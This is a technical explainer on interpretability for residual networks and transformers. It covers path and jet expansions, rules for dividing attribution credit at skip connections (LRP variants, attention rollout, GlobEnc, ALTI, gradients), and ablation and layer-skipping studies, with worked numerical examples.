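An attention head does two things. It decides how much position $i$ should read from each position $j$, which gives an attention weight $A_{ij}$. It then multiplies the vector at $j$ by a matrix, $W_{OV}$, and adds the weighted result to the stream at $i$. The attention weights depend on the input in a nonlinear way, but once they are fixed, everything else in the head is linear. Leaving out normalisation, the logits of a one-layer model at position $i$ are

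$$W_UW_E\,t_i + \sum_h\sum_j A^h_{ij}\,W_UW^h_{OV}W_E\,t_j$$

where $t_i$ identifies the token at position $i$, $W_E$ is the embedding, $W_U$ is the unembedding and $h$ runs over the heads.

The first term is the direct path. Multiplying $W_U$ by $W_E$ gives a table of how much each current token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token. A model with no layers has only this table, so the best it can do is learn how often one token follows another. In larger models, according to *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the table represents the pair statistics that the rest of the model does not handle. Its entries therefore need not match the frequencies in the training text. For example, the direct path may give a common pair a low score if a head already predicts that pair.

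The remaining terms are paths through one head. Each describes a skip-trigram, a pattern made up of an earlier source token, the current token and a possible next token. For example, when the current token is "the", a head might read from "piano" and raise the score of "keys". The current token affects how strongly the head reads from "piano", but the matrices alone determine which next-token scores "piano" raises. An analyst can therefore study the two parts separately, using only the weights.

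With two layers, there are also paths through two heads. A head in the first layer copies information from position $k$ to position $j$, and a head in the second layer carries it to position $i$. If their attention weights are 0.5 and 0.8, the path has a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and applies both heads' matrices in turn. Two layers with 12 heads each give one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through a pair.

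Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves out an important kind of interaction. A first-layer head can change where a second-layer head attends without supplying the information that the second head copies. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it, depend on this interaction. They find the right position using information that an earlier head put there. The expansion shows what the induction head copied, but not why it attended to that position.

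MLPs are harder to expand into paths because their nonlinearity acts on the signal itself. One option is to end each path at the MLP and treat the layer's output as the start of new paths. This keeps the sum exact but doesn't trace that output back to the input. Another option is to freeze the nonlinearity, much like the attention pattern. For a ReLU layer, this means recording which units are on for a given input and treating the layer as linear for that input, apart from a constant.

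In the squaring example, freezing hides the interaction between the skipped input and the first branch. At a state of 2, the branch $x^2$ gives the same output as multiplying by 2, and treating it as that multiplication assigns 2 to the skipped input and 2 to the first branch.

### Jet expansions

Chen and colleagues tried to extend path expansions to the nonlinear parts without freezing them. They use jets, which are closely related to Taylor polynomials: they approximate a function from its value and derivatives at a chosen point, the centre. When several signals arrive at a branch together, the method works like this:

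1. Take each incoming signal as a centre and build a polynomial there that approximates the branch.
2. Evaluate every polynomial at the full sum of the signals, which is the input the branch actually received.
3. Multiply the results by weights that add up to 1. The analyst can make the weights equal or choose them to keep the error small.
4. Record the difference from the branch's true output as a remainder.
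5. Use the resulting terms as centres for the next block, and finally for the model's output step.

In the squaring example, the signals are 1 from the skip and 1 from the first branch, and the true output is 4. With equal weights, the results are:

| Degree of polynomial | Term centred on the skip | Term centred on the first branch | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
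| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

At degree 2, the approximation is exact, but each polynomial then gives the full output of 4, so the two terms depend only on the weights. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would give 3.6 and 0.4, also with no remainder. A small remainder therefore does not mean the method has divided the output correctly between paths.

Splitting the polynomials further can solve this problem. Around either centre, the degree-2 polynomial splits into 1, 2 and 1, where the 1s are the two separate squares and the 2 is their interaction. Grouping matching pieces gives the same answer whatever the weights. Chen and colleagues mention that separating terms by degree could reveal interactions between blocks, but leave it to future work.

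In a real network, the remainder generally does not vanish as the degree rises, so Chen and colleagues describe the method as a way to rewrite the computation rather than approximate it. A full expansion also needs a term for each of the $2^L$ paths, which is impractical for a deep model. Analysts can instead expand only the paths they care about and leave the rest in the remainder.

One such choice reproduces the logit lens, which is a degree-0 expansion of the output step around a single intermediate state. Higher degrees add corrections for later layers' contributions. Another choice selects the paths that depend on one token and evaluates them for the whole vocabulary. This produces a table of word-pair scores, like $W_UW_E$ but for models with MLPs, and requires no text.

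Chen and colleagues report that an expansion's logits can have a cosine similarity close to 1 with the original model's. This similarity supports the expansion as a whole but is weaker evidence for any single path, because the same logits can be divided among paths in many ways.

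## Dividing credit where a skip and a branch meet

A deep network has too many paths to list, so many attribution methods start with the output's score and pass it back to the input as credit, one layer at a time. Wherever a skip and a branch meet, the method must split the credit between them.

Suppose the skip carries 3 to a junction and the branch carries −1. Their sum is 2, and the credit to divide is also 2.

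| Rule | Skip's credit | Branch's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 1 | 1 |
| In proportion to the signed values | 3 | −1 |
| In proportion to the absolute values | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Every row adds up to 2, but the rows credit the branch differently. The equal split gives it the same credit as the skip. The signed split gives it negative credit for working against the prediction, while the absolute split gives it a small positive credit. If the rest of the network passes the sum on unchanged, deleting the branch would raise the output from 2 to 3, which agrees with the signed split.

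The signed split can break down when the two signals nearly cancel. If the skip carries 3, the branch carries −2.99, and the junction receives a credit of 2, the signals sum to only 0.01, so the skip gets 600 and the branch gets −598. With an equal or absolute split, neither route can get more credit than the junction received.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a common method of this kind for image classifiers. It calls the credit relevance, and its basic rule is

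$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of a receiving unit and $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of sender $i$ to it. Each receiver's shares add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. This is the conservation rule.

$z_{ij}$ can be defined in several ways. If a unit with a relevance of 3 receives contributions of 4, 2 and −3, the basic rule passes back 4, 2 and −3. The $z^+$ rule counts only positive weights, so if activations are never negative, it passes back 2, 1 and 0. Like the absolute split, it is stable but hides the fact that some contributions oppose others.

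*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (Otsuki, Iida and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to ResNet-50, which has 16 residual blocks. The original method had no rule for skips that use a matrix to resize their signal.

The paper compares two ways to divide the relevance $R_i$ of each unit at a junction. Symmetric splitting gives $R_i/2$ to each route. Ratio-based splitting uses the absolute values of the skipped signal $s_i$ and the branch output $b_i$:

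$$R_i^{\mathrm{skip}} = R_i\,\frac{|s_i|}{|s_i|+|b_i|}, \qquad R_i^{\mathrm{branch}} = R_i\,\frac{|b_i|}{|s_i|+|b_i|}$$

Otsuki and colleagues reason that when the skip copies its signal, the branch output is the change made by the block's weights, so a larger change should get more credit. But the formula also gives positive credit to a change that lowered the unit's value, as in the opening example.

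To test the resulting maps, they ranked each image's pixels from most to least relevant. For the deletion score, they set pixels to zero in that order and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. A low score is better, because removing important pixels should make the probability fall quickly. For the insertion score, they started from a blank image and restored pixels in the same order, so a high score is better. Their main measure was the insertion score minus the deletion score.

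They also tried giving no relevance to skips that copy their signal, since those skips do not transform anything. The results on 1,000 ImageNet photographs were:

| Split | Relevance through unchanged skips | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | No | 0.543 | 0.033 | 0.510 |
| Symmetric | Yes | 0.553 | 0.036 | 0.517 |
| Ratio-based | No | 0.543 | 0.033 | 0.510 |
| Ratio-based | Yes | 0.563 | 0.018 | 0.545 |

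The best existing method in the comparison, Grad-CAM, scored 0.371, and standard LRP scored 0.011. On a dataset of bird photographs, the ratio-based version scored 0.582 and the best alternative scored 0.457. The method as a whole did well on these measures.

The evidence for the ratio itself is weaker. It improved on symmetric splitting by 0.028 in a single run. When no relevance went through the unchanged skips, the results were the same to three decimal places whichever split was used.

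Other choices had larger effects. Using a mixture of LRP rules instead of $z^+$ throughout raised the score from 0.545 to 0.644. In another comparison, rounding the finished map to eight levels raised the score from 0.376 to 0.510. Under the published formula, rounding can create ties between pixels but cannot reverse the order of any two. Since the scores depend only on the order, that gain apparently came from how the test ordered the tied pixels. Removing neighbouring pixels together may affect the classifier differently from removing scattered ones.

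In the maps, symmetric splitting scattered relevance over the background, while ratio-based splitting concentrated it on the object but left a grid pattern that Otsuki and colleagues could not yet explain. They confirmed on 100 images that the relevance at three depths added up to the predicted probability, but this check cannot show which split is better because both conserve the total.

### Artefacts from unequal magnitudes and strided skips

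Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, tried to remove the division that makes LRP unstable. In their method, a sender's credit through one receiver is

$$z_{ij} = \frac{1}{M_j}\,w_{ij}\,x_i\,z_j$$

where $x_i$ is the sender's activation, $w_{ij}$ is the weight, $z_j$ is the receiver's credit and $M_j$ is the number of inputs to the receiver. The method then adds up the credit from all receivers and scales it by another count of connections. No step within a layer divides by a sum of contributions that might be close to zero.

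The total credit is described as conserved up to a factor, but that factor can differ between units. For example, if two receivers have equal credit and the same number of inputs, but their weighted inputs add up to 4 and 1, the first passes back four times as much credit as the second.

A branch in ResNet-50 has three convolutions, and each can change the magnitude of the credit that passes through it. A skip that passes its input on unchanged also leaves the credit unchanged. When Nyiri and Gibaru added the credit from both routes directly at the junctions, the mismatched magnitudes produced artefacts in the maps.

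They attribute other artefacts to strided skips. When a block halves the height and width of its feature maps, its skip reads only every other position in each direction, so credit going back through that skip can reach only a quarter of the positions. This may contribute to the grids in Otsuki and colleagues' maps, but it does not explain why symmetric splitting, which uses the same skips, produced scattered credit instead.

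Nyiri and Gibaru's remedy is to rescale the credit from each route before adding it:

$$z_i = z_i^{\mathrm{skip}}\,\frac{T_{\mathrm{end}}^{\mathrm{skip}}}{T_{\mathrm{start}}^{\mathrm{skip}}} + z_i^{\mathrm{branch}}\,\frac{T_{\mathrm{end}}^{\mathrm{branch}}}{T_{\mathrm{start}}^{\mathrm{branch}}}$$

Here $T$ is a route's total credit at the end or start of the block. Suppose each route has a total of 2 at the end of the block, but at the start the skip has 2 and the branch has 400. Without rescaling, the branch would contribute 200 times as much credit as the skip. The formula multiplies the branch's credit by 0.005, so each route contributes 2.

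In this example, rescaling gives the two routes equal totals whatever the size of the signals they carried forward, so it resembles an equal split of the block's credit. Units within each route can still get different amounts. Rescaling also brings back division by $T_{\mathrm{start}}$, which can fail because positive and negative credits may nearly cancel in that sum. The paper acknowledges that its method avoids small denominators except at skips.

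Nyiri and Gibaru took 2,000 synthetic images, kept the pixels with the most credit and blackened the rest. ResNet-50 classified more of these images correctly when they assigned credit with their own method than when they used an older LRP rule. Two other versions of LRP were unusable on this network because one overflowed with ordinary settings and the other gave very poor maps. These tests compare whole methods, so they do not isolate the effect of rescaling at the junctions.

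### Attention rollout and the fixed half

In a transformer, dividing credit where a skip meets an attention branch also means determining how much of a token's new state comes from its own skip and how much comes from other tokens.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced a simple answer called attention rollout. They treat an attention layer as if it added a weighted average of the token states. If $V_l$ holds the states at layer $l$ and $W$ holds the attention weights, averaged over heads, then

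$$V_{l+1} = V_l + WV_l = (I+W)V_l$$

Each token's attention weights add up to 1, so each row of $I+W$ adds up to 2. Dividing by 2 gives the matrix for one layer:

$$A = 0.5\,I + 0.5\,W$$

Rollout multiplies these matrices from the first layer to the last. The result estimates how much each input token contributed to each final state.

Suppose each of two tokens gives an attention weight of 0.2 to itself and 0.8 to the other. After one layer, each token's share from itself is 0.6 (0.5 through the skip and 0.1 through attention), and its share from the other token is 0.4. After two such layers, the shares are 0.52 and 0.48.

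The fixed half comes from treating attention as a plain average, which ignores the matrix each head applies. If that matrix halved the length of every vector, attention would supply one third of the total length in this simple model, and the skip two thirds.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Rollout had a rank correlation of 0.71 with these changes, compared with 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention weights. Another version, attention flow, treats the weights as capacities and finds the maximum flow between tokens, and it had a correlation of 0.70.

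Rollout's advantage over raw attention nearly disappeared on a DistilBERT language model trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Rollout had a correlation of 0.13 with input gradients, compared with 0.09 for raw attention. Abnar and Zuidema, who proposed rollout, advise caution because it relies on simplifying assumptions.

Researchers still use the fixed half. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses it to explain a vision transformer and describes the attention matrices as part of how the model itself routes information. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) chooses rollout for vision transformers because it includes residual connections. But a fixed weight does not measure how much a skip carried. In the vision transformers that Raghu and colleagues studied, the size of the skip's signal relative to the branch's varied with depth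 and type of token.

*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) interprets rollout more cautiously, as describing how attention spreads influence rather than how the hidden states evolve.

### Measuring the mixture by vector length

In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) measured the split between the skip and the branch instead of fixing it at half. They studied BERT and RoBERTa, which learn to fill in hidden words. Both models normalise after adding the skip and the branch at each junction.

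With the attention weights and normalisation scale held at their recorded values, the output for token $i$ is an exact sum of vectors plus a constant. Kobayashi and colleagues put everything from other tokens into one vector, $c_i$. The vector $o_i$ combines the skipped state with whatever the token contributed by attending to itself. The context-mixing ratio is

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert c_i\rVert}{\lVert c_i\rVert + \lVert o_i\rVert}$$

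Normalisation divides both vectors by the same number, which does not affect the ratio, but it can change the ratio when it subtracts the mean and applies its learned gains.

The table gives the average percentage of mixing for text from Wikipedia, over all tokens and layers:

| What the measurement includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention weights, with half the credit for the skip | 48.6% | 47.9% |
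| Vector lengths, without the skip | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Vector lengths, with the skip | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Vector lengths, with the skip and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

These differences compound with depth. If all 12 of BERT-base's layers had the average ratio, multiplying the shares as rollout does would leave about 8 per cent of the credit on the path that stays at the token's own position throughout. An equal split at each layer would leave about 0.02 per cent.

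Kobayashi and colleagues trace the low ratios partly to the matrices inside the attention layer, which shorten typical vectors to about 0.88 of their length in BERT-base. Attention weights also tend to be large for frequent tokens whose vectors are short, so a lot of that weight has little effect. The gain parameters in the normalisation reduce the mixing further.

No other fixed percentage would solve the problem, because individual ratios in BERT-base ranged from 1.3 to 61.3 per cent. In the middle and later layers, the model mixed in more context at hidden words (19 to 30 per cent) than overall (15 to 20 per cent), as its training task would require. The average ratio also fell from 37 per cent in BERT-tiny to 15 per cent in BERT-large.

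The ratio still depends only on length. In the opening example, if $o_i = 3$ and $c_i = -1$, it gives other tokens 25 per cent of the credit, as the absolute split does, and does not show that those tokens reduced the total.

### GlobEnc and the rest of the layer

An attention block is only the first half of a transformer layer. In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) extended the vector-length measurement to the second skip connection and the second normalisation. They left out the feed-forward branch's direct contribution because its nonlinear function does not split into one term per token. They then multiplied the shares across layers, as in rollout.

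One comparison of methods used BERT, trained separately to classify sentiment, judge whether one sentence follows from another (inference) and detect hate speech. It measured the rank correlation between each token's gradient times input and that token's share of the final state.

| Shares used in rollout | Sentiment | Inference | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, fixed half | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
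| Attention weights, measured mixing | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, fixed half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths, measured skip | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Measured skip and first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| GlobEnc: measured skip and both normalisations | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Measuring the skip connection's share, instead of assuming it is half, improved the correlation with gradient times input on every task, whether the method used attention weights or vector lengths. This is good evidence against assuming a fixed half, if gradient times input is a reasonable standard.

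Adding the first normalisation made the measurement of the attention block more complete, but the correlation on sentiment fell from 0.73 to −0.21. It recovered only when Modarressi and colleagues also added the second normalisation. Evidently, an exact account of half a layer can mislead when an analyst chains it across a whole network.

### ALTI and the direction of a vector

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, objected to using length alone. A long vector may point away from the sum, and a few units with unusually large values can dominate its length. Their method, ALTI, instead measures how close each token's vector $T_j$ is to the attention block's output $y$:

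$$c_j = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y-T_j\rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y-T_k\rVert_1\big)}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. As in the other transformer methods, a token's own vector includes the contribution from its skip connection. Multiplying the resulting shares across layers gives each input token's score.

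ALTI divides the credit differently in the opening example. The token's own signal, 3, is a distance of 1 from the output of 2, so its unnormalised score is 2 − 1 = 1. The other token's signal, −1, is a distance of 3 from the output, so its score would be 2 − 3 = −1, which the formula replaces with zero. The token's own signal therefore gets all the credit, and the result doesn't show that the other signal opposed it.

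With signals of 4 and −2, the sum would still be 2, but both scores would be zero, so the shares would be undefined. Both scores are less likely to be zero with hundreds of units, but ALTI can still discard strong opposing signals.

The main test removed the tokens with the highest scores and measured the average fall in the probability of the predicted class. This measure is called comprehensiveness, and a larger fall is better. The results for BERT on three collections of reviews were:

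| Method | SST-2 (short) | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.074 | 0.076 | 0.090 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.118 | 0.207 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.223 | 0.111 | 0.214 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.255 | 0.308 |

ALTI also did best on sufficiency, which measures how much the probability falls when only the highest-scoring tokens remain. A comparison that kept the rollout procedure the same supports ALTI's scoring rule more specifically. On SST-2, a version of ALTI scored 0.300 for comprehensiveness, while a version that used vector length scored 0.134.

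Unlike Modarressi and colleagues, Ferrando and colleagues found that adding the second normalisation made almost no difference. The two studies measured contribution differently and judged success by different standards, so a component's importance seems to depend on both choices.

ALTI also stops before the classifier, so it gives the same scores for every possible class. The scores can show that a token strongly influenced the final state, but not whether the token made a positive or negative prediction more likely.

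### Carrying vectors instead of percentages

Converting each layer's vectors to percentages discards their directions, even when the percentages are accurate. Suppose one token contributes (1, 0) to a state in one layer and (−1, 0) to the same state in the next. The vectors cancel, but both have length 1, so a method that records only lengths would credit the token twice.

*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) keeps a separate vector for each input token and carries it through the network without mixing the vectors between layers. Where a skip and a branch meet, the analyst can add each token's two vectors, so no rule for dividing credit is needed. The analyst can then convert each token's final vector into a positive or negative contribution to a prediction.

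Modarressi and colleagues report that DecompX consistently did better than existing gradient-based and vector-based methods on standard tests. But carrying vectors solves the problem of dividing credit only at the addition, not inside the branches. A sum has no unique division once it passes through a nonlinear function, as the squaring example for path expansions showed.

### Gradients at a junction

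A gradient avoids dividing credit in a different way, by going in full to both the skip and the branch at a junction. The Jacobian expansion and the single-block formula in *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) both show this. There is no fixed total to conserve, because a gradient measures sensitivity, not an amount of credit.

Multiplying the gradient by a signal's value gives that signal's amount of credit. At the junction in the opening example, the gradient is 1 for both signals, so the amounts are 3 and −1, as in the signed split. If $g$ is the gradient and the credit is $g(s+b)$, the signed split gives shares of $gs$ and $gb$. Computing them this way requires no division, so they stay finite even when $s$ and $b$ nearly cancel.

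The difficulty comes when the analyst traces the branch's credit back to $x$. Suppose $x = 3$ and the branch computes $F(x) = -x^2/9$, which gives −1. The branch's slope there is −2/3, so gradient times input credits the branch with −2 instead of −1. Adding the skip's 3 gives a total of 1, although the output is 2.

Integrated Gradients corrects the total. With $m$ steps along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input, the score for input $k$ is

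$$(x_k-x'_k)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{c=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}\Big(x'+\frac{c}{m}(x-x')\Big)$$

where $f$ is the output. With enough steps, the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Because the gradient is a sum over the two routes, the analyst can average each route separately:

| Method | Through the skip | Through the branch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −0.67 | 0.33 |
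| Gradient times input | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 6 | −3 | 3 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients recovers the signed split with a baseline of 0, but the signs reverse with a baseline of 6. At a baseline of 6, the block also outputs 2, because the skip carries 6 and the branch carries −4. Moving from 6 to 3 lowers the skipped signal by 3 and raises the branch output by 3. Both splits are correct relative to their own baselines, so a split from Integrated Gradients is hard to interpret without knowing its baseline. For text, Ferrando and colleagues used a baseline in which a mask token replaced every word.

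Kobayashi and colleagues point out that a gradient alone ignores the size of the input vector. Multiplying the gradient by the input corrects this. Nyiri and Gibaru object that a ReLU unit that is off has a gradient of zero, even though its being off may matter to the prediction. Multiplication does not solve this problem, and averaging gradients along a line from a baseline to the input helps only if the unit switches on somewhere along that line.

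### What deletion and insertion tests can establish

Deleting or inserting inputs tests whether a method has ranked them usefully. Ferrando and colleagues cite evidence that two such tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, distinguish faithful explanations from random ones better than other common tests. A method that consistently fails them is probably a poor guide to which inputs matter.

But these tests check credit at the input, while a splitting rule divides it at a junction inside the network. If the skip and the branch in the opening example both lead back to the same pixel, that pixel gets a total credit of 2 under all three rules, so no test of its credit could distinguish between them.

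Suppose instead that the skip leads to pixel P and the branch to pixel Q. The signed split credits P with 3 and Q with −1, while the absolute split credits P with 1.5 and Q with 0.5. Both rank P first, so their deletion and insertion scores are identical, even though only the signed split shows that Q lowered the output.

In Nyiri and Gibaru's tests on handwritten digits, accuracy first rose and then fell as they restored more pixels in order of signed credit. They took this as a sign that pixels with negative credit also mattered.

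Altered inputs create another problem, because the network did not learn from images full of black pixels or sentences with missing words. Ferrando and colleagues note that deletion tests can favour attribution methods that also work by altering the input. Nyiri and Gibaru kept the most relevant pixels instead of removing them because the shape of a removed region could influence the classifier. The shape of the region they kept, set against a black background, could influence it too.

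A low score is not decisive either. In Otsuki and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, Integrated Gradients had an insertion-minus-deletion score of −0.011, far below Grad-CAM's. Yet with enough steps, it accounts almost exactly for the change in output from a baseline, and it was the best of the gradient methods in Ferrando and colleagues' comparison on text.

A fairer comparison of splitting rules would use the same propagation rule inside the branches, treat ties and any smoothing the same way, and repeat the test on several trained networks. It would still show only which rule ranks inputs better. To check the credit assigned at a junction, an experimenter has to change the skipped signal or the branch output there and measure the effect on the prediction.

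## Removing a skip or a branch from a trained network

In ablation, an experimenter removes a signal from a trained network without changing the weights, then measures how much the output changes to find out what the signal contributes. At a junction, the experimenter can delete the branch, delete the skip, or cut a single direct connection, and each removal tests something different.

### What each operation removes

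In a residual block, $h_l = h_{l-1} + f_l(h_{l-1})$, the operations are:

- **Deleting the branch** leaves $h_l = h_{l-1}$. This tests how much the output depends on what the block adds.
- **Deleting the skip** leaves $h_l = f_l(h_{l-1})$. The stream loses the embedding and everything earlier branches wrote, except for whatever this branch reproduces. This tests whether the later layers can work from the branch output alone.
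- **Cutting a direct connection** removes one sender's signal from one receiver, while the hidden units still get the true input. This tests how much the output depends on that route.

The two-block network from the discussion of paths shows the difference. Its branches compute $x$ and $x^2$, and the input is 1.

| Operation | State entering block 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
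| Delete the second branch | 2 | 2 |
| Delete the skip around the second branch | 2 | 4 |
| Cut the input's direct connection to the output | 2 | 1 + 4 = 5 |

The skip around the second branch carries a value of 2, with 1 from the input and 1 from the first branch. Deleting the skip removes both contributions, whereas cutting the input's direct connection removes only the input's contribution.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) notes that replacing a component's output is the same as replacing it on every connection that leaves the component. In the exclusive-or network, $y = x_1 + x_2 - 2h$, the input $x_1$ affects the output both directly and through the hidden unit $h$. When both inputs are 1, cutting only the direct connection from $x_1$ lowers the output from 0 to −1, while setting $x_1$ to 0 everywhere raises it to 1.

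### Choosing a replacement value

Ablation replaces a signal with another value. Zero ablation uses zero, as in deleting a residual branch. Mean ablation uses the signal's average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its value on another input chosen at random.

None of these replacements carries any information about the current input, yet they can disagree about which part of a network matters more. The table shows the exclusive-or network's output after ablating either both direct connections or the hidden unit:

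| Inputs | Original output | Direct signal set to 0 | Hidden unit set to 0 | Direct signal set to its mean | Hidden unit set to its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Mean squared error | | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The direct connections look more important than the hidden unit under zero ablation, but less important under mean ablation. Resampling gives the same order as mean ablation, with expected errors of 1.0 for the direct connections and 1.5 for the hidden unit.

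Zero is the value of the direct signal for the input 00, so it is not neutral here. The result of zero ablation also depends on how the hidden unit is coded, which is arbitrary. Suppose the hidden unit were on for every input except 11, with an output weight of +2 and an output bias of −2. The network would compute the same function, but zero ablation of the hidden unit would give an error of 3.0 instead of 1.0. Mean ablation would still give 0.75.

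Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement does damage. Deletion removes information about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which may match a different input or conflict with the network's other signals.

They give the example of a classifier that relies on one component to tell two inputs apart and is always certain of its answer. Without that component's information, the sensible output would be a probability of 50 per cent for each answer. The KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the original output and this one would be about 0.69. Inserting the component's value for the other input instead makes the classifier certain of the wrong answer, and the divergence is infinite.

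To keep spoofing to a minimum, their method, optimal ablation, uses the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;a),\,M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the original output, $M(x;a)$ is the output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference. The search starts from the mean and adjusts the constant by gradient descent. No input-independent replacement does less damage on average, because a random replacement picks among constants, none of which beats the best one. If the output is linear in the component and the loss is squared error, the best constant is the mean. The errors of 0.5 and 0.75 in the table are therefore also those of optimal ablation.

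Li and Janson compared the methods on all 156 attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 Small, using a task where the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7 per cent as much as resampling and 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage from the usual methods therefore came from the replacement value rather than from the loss of the component's information.

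Counterfactual ablation takes the replacement value from a closely matched input, here the same sentence with different names. Its rankings had the highest rank correlation with those from optimal ablation, at 0.907, and the lowest with those from zero ablation, at 0.590.

Neither optimal ablation nor mean ablation detects when a network depends on a branch's constant output. If a branch adds 5 on every input, both methods give it an importance score of zero, even if the network would fail without that 5. Zero ablation would reveal the dependence. Mean and optimal ablation are therefore better suited to measuring what a branch conveys about the input, and zero ablation to testing whether the network can run without the branch.

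### Deleting and reordering blocks in image networks

An influential early study by Veit and colleagues in 2016 used zero ablation. They deleted the branch of one block at a time from their trained 54-block image classifier, leaving the skip in place. They also deleted one layer at a time from a 15-layer VGG network, which has no skips. Both networks sorted small photographs into ten classes.

Deleting any layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance, but most deletions from the residual network made no noticeable difference. The exceptions were the downsampling blocks, which reduce the height and width of the feature maps. Deleting a branch from one of these blocks reduced accuracy modestly, even though the resizing skip remained. A 200-layer residual network trained on ImageNet gave similar results, but its downsampling blocks mattered more.

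When Veit and colleagues deleted several blocks at random, the error rose smoothly with the number deleted. It went from 6.10 per cent in the intact network to around 20 per cent with ten blocks gone, though they describe the drop in performance up to that point as slight. Performance fell severely with twenty gone.

They also swapped random pairs of blocks, leaving out the downsampling blocks. The error again rose smoothly as the order moved further from the original, although the swaps put some late transformations before early ones.

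Their explanation was that deleting one block removes only half of a residual network's paths, whereas a plain network has a single path to lose. Deletions mostly remove long paths. If $d$ of $n$ blocks are gone, the fraction of paths of order $k$ that survive is

$$\binom{n-d}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Deleting ten of the 54 blocks leaves intact 34 per cent of the paths through 5 branches, 1.5 per cent of those through 17 and 0.04 per cent of those through 27. Almost all of the gradient in this network came from paths through 5 to 17 branches, so Veit and colleagues argued that many of the paths that mattered were still intact, but by this formula that is true only of the shorter paths in that range.

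The contrast with VGG is weak evidence that the paths behave like an ensemble. Deleting a plain layer gives the next layer activations in a form it never received in training, whereas deleting a residual branch only removes what the branch would have added to the state. If that addition is small, the output will barely change, whether or not the paths depend on one another.

### Skipping layers in language models

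Deletion studies of language models also look at how the change spreads through later layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, used this procedure:

1. Run a prompt through the model and record the residual stream $h_l$ at every layer.
2. Run the prompt again, but skip layer $s$ by passing its input straight to the next layer. This deletes both the attention and the MLP branch. Record the new stream, $\bar h_l$.
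3. For every later layer $l$, compute the relative change in what it adds to the stream:

$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1}-h_l) - (\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert}$$

4. Take the largest value over all token positions and prompts, because the model may use some layers only rarely.

For example, a later layer might normally add (3, 4) but add (3, 1) when layer $s$ is missing. The change has length 3 and the original has length 5, so the score is 3/5 = 0.6.

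Csordás and colleagues ran most of their tests on Llama 3.1 70B with ten school maths problems from GSM8K. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly changed what later layers added. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less, though the second-half layers were just as important for the model's output.

A variant of the test separated a layer's effect on the current prediction from its effect on future ones. The researchers skipped a layer only up to a chosen token position and measured the effects at later positions. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect there, except for a few layers at the very top. The researchers concluded that the second half mainly refines the prediction of the next token and does not compute intermediate results for later use. Logit lens readings support this, since they also began to approach the final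 output about halfway through the model.

They also checked whether later layers mattered more for harder maths problems and for questions that required more steps. They averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer by its effect on future positions, and found no sign that this average rose with difficulty.

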